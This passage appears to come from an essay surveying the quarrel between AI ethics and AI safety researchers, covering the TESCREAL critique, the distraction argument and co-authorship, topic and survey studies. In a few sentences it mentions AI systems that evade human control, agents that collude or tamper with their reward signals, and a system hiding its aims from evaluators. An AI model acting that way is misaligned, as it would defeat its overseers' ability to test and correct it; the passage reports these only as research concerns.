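In April 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres expanded the criticism of longtermism into a genealogy in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a group of overlapping movements that expect technology to transform humanity. In the Truthdig article "What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?", Torres explained that the same names kept appearing in several of the movements and that spelling out every connection had become unmanageable. Gebru said she was mainly interested in eugenics. In Bender's approving summary, Gebru and Torres trace these movements to the eugenics of 20th-century Britain and America, which ranked people by supposedly inherited intelligence.

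Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, research director of Gebru's institute DAIR, published *The AI Con* in 2025. They argue that "doomers", who fear all-powerful AI, and "boosters", who sell it, believe the same exaggerated story. Bender later said the con works on several levels. In her account, it exploits readers' habit of imagining a mind behind fluent text, and companies then sell chatbots as nearly ready for medicine, law or teaching. Because unrelated products share the label "AI", she says, people also credit those products with some of the chatbots' apparent intelligence.

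In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post from May about misreadings of the 2021 paper, Bender (2026) wrote that she would never call AI a stochastic parrot, because she rejects "AI" as a description of any technology. Her 2026 encyclopedia article presents AI as, among other things, an ideology and a way to centralize power.

### The distraction argument

The distraction argument holds that public attention, money and regulators' time for AI are limited, that talk of extinction uses some of them up, and that they would be better used on present harms, which are certain. Bender and Hanna made this argument in August 2023 in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which the print edition called "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Their example was a set of voluntary commitments that AI executives had made to President Biden that summer. They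 called the commitments "toothless" and thought the commitments should have dealt with wrongful arrests, wage theft and housing discrimination instead of hinting at a theoretical apocalypse.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has worked mostly on the safety side, questioned the first premise in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He pointed out that total attention need not stay fixed. Suppose safety and ethics share 100 units of attention and safety takes ten more. If the total stays at 100, ethics loses ten. But if the alarm about extinction makes people care about AI in general and the total rises to 115, ethics gains five. A few researchers have begun to test which of these happens.

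A different reply is that the same work can serve both causes. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future harms have common causes, above all that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. Their example was an American health system whose algorithm used past spending to estimate how much care patients needed. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them, although its designers had wanted to allocate care by need. A much more powerful system with a badly chosen goal would fail in the same way on a larger scale.

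This works well for errors of that kind, and for remedies such as outside audits, which could catch both biased software and systems that evade human control. It works less well when a system does exactly what its owner wants. For example, a company that trains on artists' work without paying them does not have an alignment problem. Brauner and Chan admitted that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

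Häggström had expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". The closest he found on the safety side were an occasional snide remark and Hinton's comment that AI replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Hinton added that those needed urgent attention too. Häggström wrote that safety researchers "pretty much never express annoyance" at AI ethicists' work. This is one person's reading of the literature and of conversations with colleagues. Public statements are good evidence of who took which position, when, and in answer to whom, but they cannot show how common a view is, because the people who write essays and open letters may be unusual in their fields.

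### Weighing speculative risks against observed ones

On the day of the extinction statement, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the fast.ai co-founder Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accepted that progress might have made a rogue AI more likely, but argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres. The executives had not, so the signatories presumably believed the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could predict. In that case, it made sense to start with harms people could already study and reduce. Lazar and colleagues also expected "rogue humans" using AI to cause any given disaster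 well before a rogue AI could.

Their inference from the executives' behaviour is weak, because someone can believe that a danger is ten years away and that preparing for it will take ten years. Hendrycks made this point to O'Brien by comparing the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s, who urged caution before anyone had a bomb. Brauner and Chan noted that Hinton expected AI to surpass human abilities within five to 20 years, and that climate policy routinely looks that far ahead.

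The claim that the danger needs an unpredictable breakthrough has also become less convincing. Häggström observed in 2024 that many estimates of when AI might rival humanity had fallen from decades to single-digit years. These shorter estimates make it harder to postpone the question of whether AI will escape control, though they do not show that it will.

Researchers can count wrongful arrests, but nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from past cases. More argument about AI is unlikely to settle the disagreement between people who put extinction first because they think a small probability of an enormous loss should dominate and people who distrust any probability without data behind it. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had co-written another of the papers in the pause letter's footnote and also objected to the citation, avoided part of this problem. She told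 Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make existing threats such as nuclear war and climate change worse.

### Who benefits from talk of powerful AI

Several critics argued that warnings about powerful AI help the companies that make it, because a product that could end the world sounds impressive and a government frightened of future systems may write rules that only the largest companies can meet. Lazar and colleagues warned against leaders who want to profit from bringing people fire and also be "trusted as the firefighters". Mitchell said the pause letter promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters.

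Tegmark found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down a competitor, and said Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. The letter is a poor example of corporate advertising, since leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the pause it called for. The charge fits the extinction statement better, because the heads of three leading labs signed it and it did not commit them to anything specific. Brauner and Chan replied that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry.

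A warning may be true even if companies gain from it. The argument is a good reason to check who wrote a proposed regulation and who could afford to comply with it, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

### Motives and ancestry

The TESCREAL argument goes further, because it concerns what AI safety researchers ultimately want. Torres thinks safety researchers and the people racing to build AGI share a vision of the future, so even the researchers now calling for a slowdown cannot be trusted. In Torres's view, they will join the race once they believe they have solved alignment. Torres told Popular Science, in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that longtermists had promoted AGI as a "messianic thing", billionaires had believed them, and now they were alarmed at how fast it was coming.

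Häggström conceded that the heads of the leading labs had signed a warning about extinction and kept racing, and that until recently safety researchers had hardly dared to suggest slowing down. But he dismissed much of the TESCREAL paper as "grievance archaeology" and accused Gebru and Torres of cutting the end off Hinton's comment, where Hinton says that bias and discrimination need confronting urgently. The complaint is fair, because the omission makes Hinton sound indifferent to present harms.

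However, Häggström also speculated about his opponents' psychology, and labelled it as speculation. He suggested that ethicists who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups may find it hard to take seriously a disaster that kills everyone equally. This has the same weakness as the argument he was criticizing, because explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false.

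A movement's ancestry matters in deciding whom to trust. If it has a history of ranking people by intelligence, outsiders have good reason to ask whose interests its "beneficial" AGI would serve. Ancestry matters much less to the basic safety argument, which needs only the premises that people may build machines far more capable than themselves and that those machines may end up with goals nobody wanted. Neither premise is about the far future. Häggström, who still accepts longtermism, recommends leaving it out of public debate and telling people that they and their families could die within years.

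The TESCREAL paper's argument about testing does not depend on ancestry either. Gebru and Torres point out that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but AGI is too undefined for a proper safety test. Safety researchers also worry about testing. Häggström notes that a system able to hide its aims would be very hard to evaluate.

### Differences on the harms side

Mitchell's later work is closer to AI safety than her comments on the pause letter might suggest. In "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" (2025), she and three colleagues at Hugging Face ranked AI agents by how much control the user gives up. The ranking runs from a model that has no effect on what the surrounding program does next to one that writes and runs new code without human supervision. They argued that the risks to people rise with each step and that nobody should build agents of the last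 kind. One of their examples was from 1980, when computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people caught the mistake by checking other warning systems.

A safety researcher could agree with nearly all of this. But Mitchell and her colleagues started from products already on sale and from users handing over control, and their argument did not depend on a superintelligence that seeks power. Bender also wants people to keep control, but in her 2026 article she treats machine autonomy mainly as a story that lets people avoid responsibility. When Albania announced that a chatbot would decide public tenders, she wrote that the officials were shirking decisions voters had elected them to make. Bender credits Mitchell with the 2021 paper's warning that imitating human behaviour was a "bright line" for AI developers, so Mitchell had been thinking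 about what such systems might do since at least then.

Some on the harms side differ from Bender in other ways. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) thought AI safety's mainly technical agenda inadequate but did not reject the subject. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but complains that longtermists and effective altruists receive outsized resources. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, whose AI criticism Bender cites approvingly, recounts in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* that he told readers he was "kind of done" with the parrot framing for AI agents. Bender questioned him about it in public.

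### The case against two camps

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge had tried to prevent the dispute in 2019. In "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI", a short article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they argued that dividing the field into two camps was a mistake and that the connections between them deserved more attention. In 2023 Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the pause letter, which did more than almost anything else to make the division public.

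Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary* (2024), went further and called the binary false. They found considerable goodwill between the communities and a wider range of opinion than the division into two camps suggests. They worried that the stereotype was self-reinforcing, because people who privately agree with the other side may keep quiet if they think they are alone. They therefore recommended that researchers say publicly when they agree with their opponents. Gebru and colleagues had done this to a small extent when they endorsed the pause letter's proposal for watermarks, but almost all the coverage was about the rest of their reply.

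The division into two camps also leaves out people who think the real danger is too much caution. Häggström calls them accelerationists and sees them as the natural opponents of both ethics and safety. Yet in a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun joined Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell) in arguing against Bengio and Tegmark that AI posed no existential risk. Torres would group the accelerationists with the safety researchers. Alliances vary depending on whether people are debating how fast to build AI, what to fear or whom to trust.

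Bristow and colleagues also suggested assigning different concerns to different teams within one institution. That could work for people who disagree about priorities, such as Lazar and Hendrycks, but Bender would see no reason to fund a team to work on a danger she considers imaginary. Their advice to test disputed claims empirically is more promising for the distraction argument, since researchers can measure where attention and money go.

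## What studies of papers, researchers and the public have measured

Since 2022, researchers have tried to measure how far the divide extends beyond the people who argue about it in public. They have mapped who writes papers with whom, compared the papers' topics and surveyed the people who write them. Two political scientists have also tested in experiments whether talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms.

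### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords for safety or ethics, then had a language model discard those that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers, about a third of them from NLP conferences.

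Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as safety if it matched only safety keywords, as ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and as mixed otherwise. They classified authors the same way, by adding up their papers. They then drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper in the collection.

Homophily is the tendency to associate with people like oneself. In this network it is a simple fraction:

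homophily = links within a group / all links

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo work on safety and have all written papers with one another, which makes three links. Dev and Eli work on ethics and have written together, and Cleo has also written with Dev. Four of the five links are within a group, so homophily is 80 percent. Whether that is high depends on what chance would produce, which here is about 40 percent because only four of the ten possible pairs share a field.

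Homophily, the share of links that stay within a group, was 83.1 percent in the real network. With 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, random links between specialists would stay within a group only about half the time, so specialists do prefer their own side.

However, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 percent, were mixed. Suppose Fay has written one paper on gender bias and another on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, and has worked with Ana, Ben, Dev and Eli. Counting her four links would lower homophily in the example from 80 to 44 percent, because only four of the nine links would be within a group. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left such links out. They report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links stay within the group, and those two figures give 83.1 percent overall only if links to mixed authors are excluded.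 The 83.1 percent figure therefore applies to the specialists, who are slightly less than half of the network.

The labels are also imprecise. In a check on 225 papers sorted by hand, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but the choice between "safety" and "ethics" still depended on the keywords. The safety list includes "dual-use AI" and "AI misuse", so a paper on dual use, one of the Valencia workshop's themes, could count as safety research.

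Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors. In the example, Ana reaches Eli in three steps, through Cleo and Dev. Among pairs with one safety and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were within five steps of each other. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random over the same network, the figure was 21.5 percent. Their results for specialists at different distances were:

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
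|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author was more likely to reach a safety author than to reach another ethics author, so part of the distance between the fields comes from how scattered ethics researchers are. By seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

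The paper claims that a handful of people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors lie on the shortest paths to nearly everyone.

Roytburg and Miller tested how fragile the connection was by deleting the best-connected authors. After 100 deletions, the share of paths through the top 1 percent fell to zero. One percent of 4,564 is about 46 people, so the test may have deleted the group it was measuring. The share also fell to zero in the randomized networks. The figures for the top 5 percent are more informative. After 200 deletions, their share fell from 88.1 to 50.8 percent in the real network and from 86.4 to 47.5 percent with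 shuffled labels, almost the same drop. The study provides good evidence that specialists keep to their own side, but little evidence that the link between the sides is unusually fragile.

### What the papers are about

Researchers who never write papers together may still study the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers were every paper published since 2018 at two conferences, FAccT, where "Stochastic Parrots" appeared, and AIES, which covers AI, ethics and society. AI safety had no equivalent conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added papers from 35 laboratories and other organizations, and from individual researchers, to an earlier collection. One of them then labeled the papers from both sets in random order, assigning each up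 to three types of risk.

Some risks appeared almost entirely on one side. Ethics researchers wrote about software that manages workers, data collected without consent, and people who have no way to challenge an automated decision. Safety researchers wrote about AI agents that collude, systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and tampering with the reward signals that train an agent. Ethics researchers also often involved the people a system would affect, while safety researchers almost never did.

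Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven areas of risk that both fields studied, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and poorly documented data, which had concerned Bender and Mitchell since 2018. The two fields often studied the same problem for different reasons. Ethics researchers traced where data came from to hold developers accountable, while safety researchers wanted to know what a model had memorized and what it could do. Ethics researchers mostly wanted explanations that would help people when a system failed, and safety researchers wanted explanations that would prevent the failure.

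To see whether the fields were converging, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity between the two sets of papers rose over the years, with safety papers moving towards the ethics average rather than the reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have caused some of the recent rise by making scientific prose more uniform. Growing interest in language models could also have contributed, since papers about the same systems share vocabulary even if their authors disagree about the danger.

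The ethics sample contains nothing from ACL's conferences, where much of the later research on bias in language technology appeared. That research is often as technical as safety research, so leaving it out may make the two fields look further apart than they are.

### What researchers believe

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed the workshop's field, NLP, in May and June 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT. They analysed answers from 327 people who had written at least two papers for ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those who qualified. Americans were heavily over-represented, and many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

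Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The figure was 46 percent among women and 53 percent among people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority. Michael and colleagues suggested that the harm AI already does to these groups may have made them more pessimistic about controlling it in future. If so, worry about present harms and worry about catastrophe can have the same source. Some respondents objected to the question's wording, either because they would have agreed with a milder comparison than nuclear war or because they rejected the idea that machines make decisions at all.

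On the question behind the "stochastic parrot", 51 percent of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Men agreed more often than women (58 to 37 percent), and people in the United States more often than people in Europe (61 to 31 percent). Respondents who agreed were more likely to think recent progress was leading towards AGI, with a rank correlation of 0.42 on a scale from -1 to 1. But women, who were less likely to agree, were more likely than men to find a catastrophe plausible.

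Michael and colleagues also looked for opinions that tended to go together. The largest cluster resembled the public quarrel, because it combined the belief that language models can understand language with a lack of concern about their carbon footprint. But another cluster combined concern about AGI with concern about carbon and about releasing easily misused systems. These clusters accounted for only 11.7 and 5.5 percent of the variation in the answers, so neither describes most respondents well.

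The results of later surveys depend heavily on the question asked. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024 that asked thousands of AI researchers, including language researchers, to name the one thing that worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). O'Donovan and colleagues took the result as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. But respondents could name only one worry, so a low percentage doesn't mean that researchers think a risk is unimportant. Only 4.5 percent named bias, and 4 percent named alignment and control. The response rate was 7.6 percent, and the answers are now more than two years old.

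In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts, an organization that focuses on existential risk, asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half of the respondents put it at 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part because many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. A person can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about other harms from AI, such as fraud.

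Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared safety researchers with other AI experts. Of 111 respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 4.71 among safety researchers, 3.95 among academics and 3.71 in industry. The three groups differed more on whether people overstate those risks, with averages of 1.57, 3.27 and 3.57 in the same order. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

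The most recent of these surveys put present and catastrophic risks on one list. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study in late 2025, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 participants included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had argued in 2019 against dividing the field into two camps. When asked for their three greatest concerns over the next five years, 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 percent the centralization of power, 22.1 percent disinformation and 21.6 percent dangerous capabilities. These concerns include priorities of both communities, and no concern was chosen by a majority.

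Saeri and colleagues also reported that the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is a far lower threshold than the one in the extinction statement.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

According to the distraction argument, if public concern is limited, people who read about extinction should worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this prediction in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

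Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

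As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

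In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a rise of 0.11 points, which was not significant. The margin of error on that estimate is about 0.3 points, so a small drop remains possible, but one as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

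Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence against a large, immediate distraction effect on individuals. The experiments do not show what happens after months of alarming news. Participants could also rate everything as serious, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and foundations have limited budgets.

### Funding and policy attention

The distraction argument is more plausible for money and policymakers' time than for concern, because money and time are scarcer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats funding, agenda-setting and regulatory attention as questions that remain open after Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. It contrasts their result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also think funding strongly influences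 the divide, but their data covers only the content of papers.

Some critics think talk of extinction attracts money to AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) repeats a charge that wealthy countries' focus on existential risk intensifies investment in the digital economy, at the expense of people already suffering colonial injustices. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, questioned whether this focus causes the investment. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that rapid investment then made people more worried about extinction. They also pointed out that more investment would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms. Their explanation fits the order of events in 2022 and 2023, but it is a causal argument rather than a measurement.

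The Global Digital Compact article reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee responsible still thought a catastrophe could not be ruled out. So at least some legislators had heard both sides and put present harms first, though this shows little about how governments in general divide their time. A direct test would compare grants or legislative hearings before and after an event such as the 2023 extinction statement, and estimate what would have happened without it.

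### The workshop as a possible cause

The studies of papers and of researchers both find distinct priorities but also considerable overlap, and the experiments suggest that the public can worry about both kinds of harm at once. These studies cannot show that the Valencia workshop caused the divide. The papers that Roytburg and Miller studied begin in 2020, and the ethics conferences that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied begin in 2018, so neither study measures how separate the fields were before the workshop in April 2017. The surveys and experiments came later still, and none compared workshop participants with similar people who had not taken part.

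A better test would extend the co-authorship network back to about 2012 and check whether the workshop's organizers, authors and reviewers became less likely than other NLP researchers with similar careers to write papers with safety researchers after 2017. This test might still reveal little, because the AI safety field was so small in 2016 that there may have been few collaborations between the two groups to begin with.
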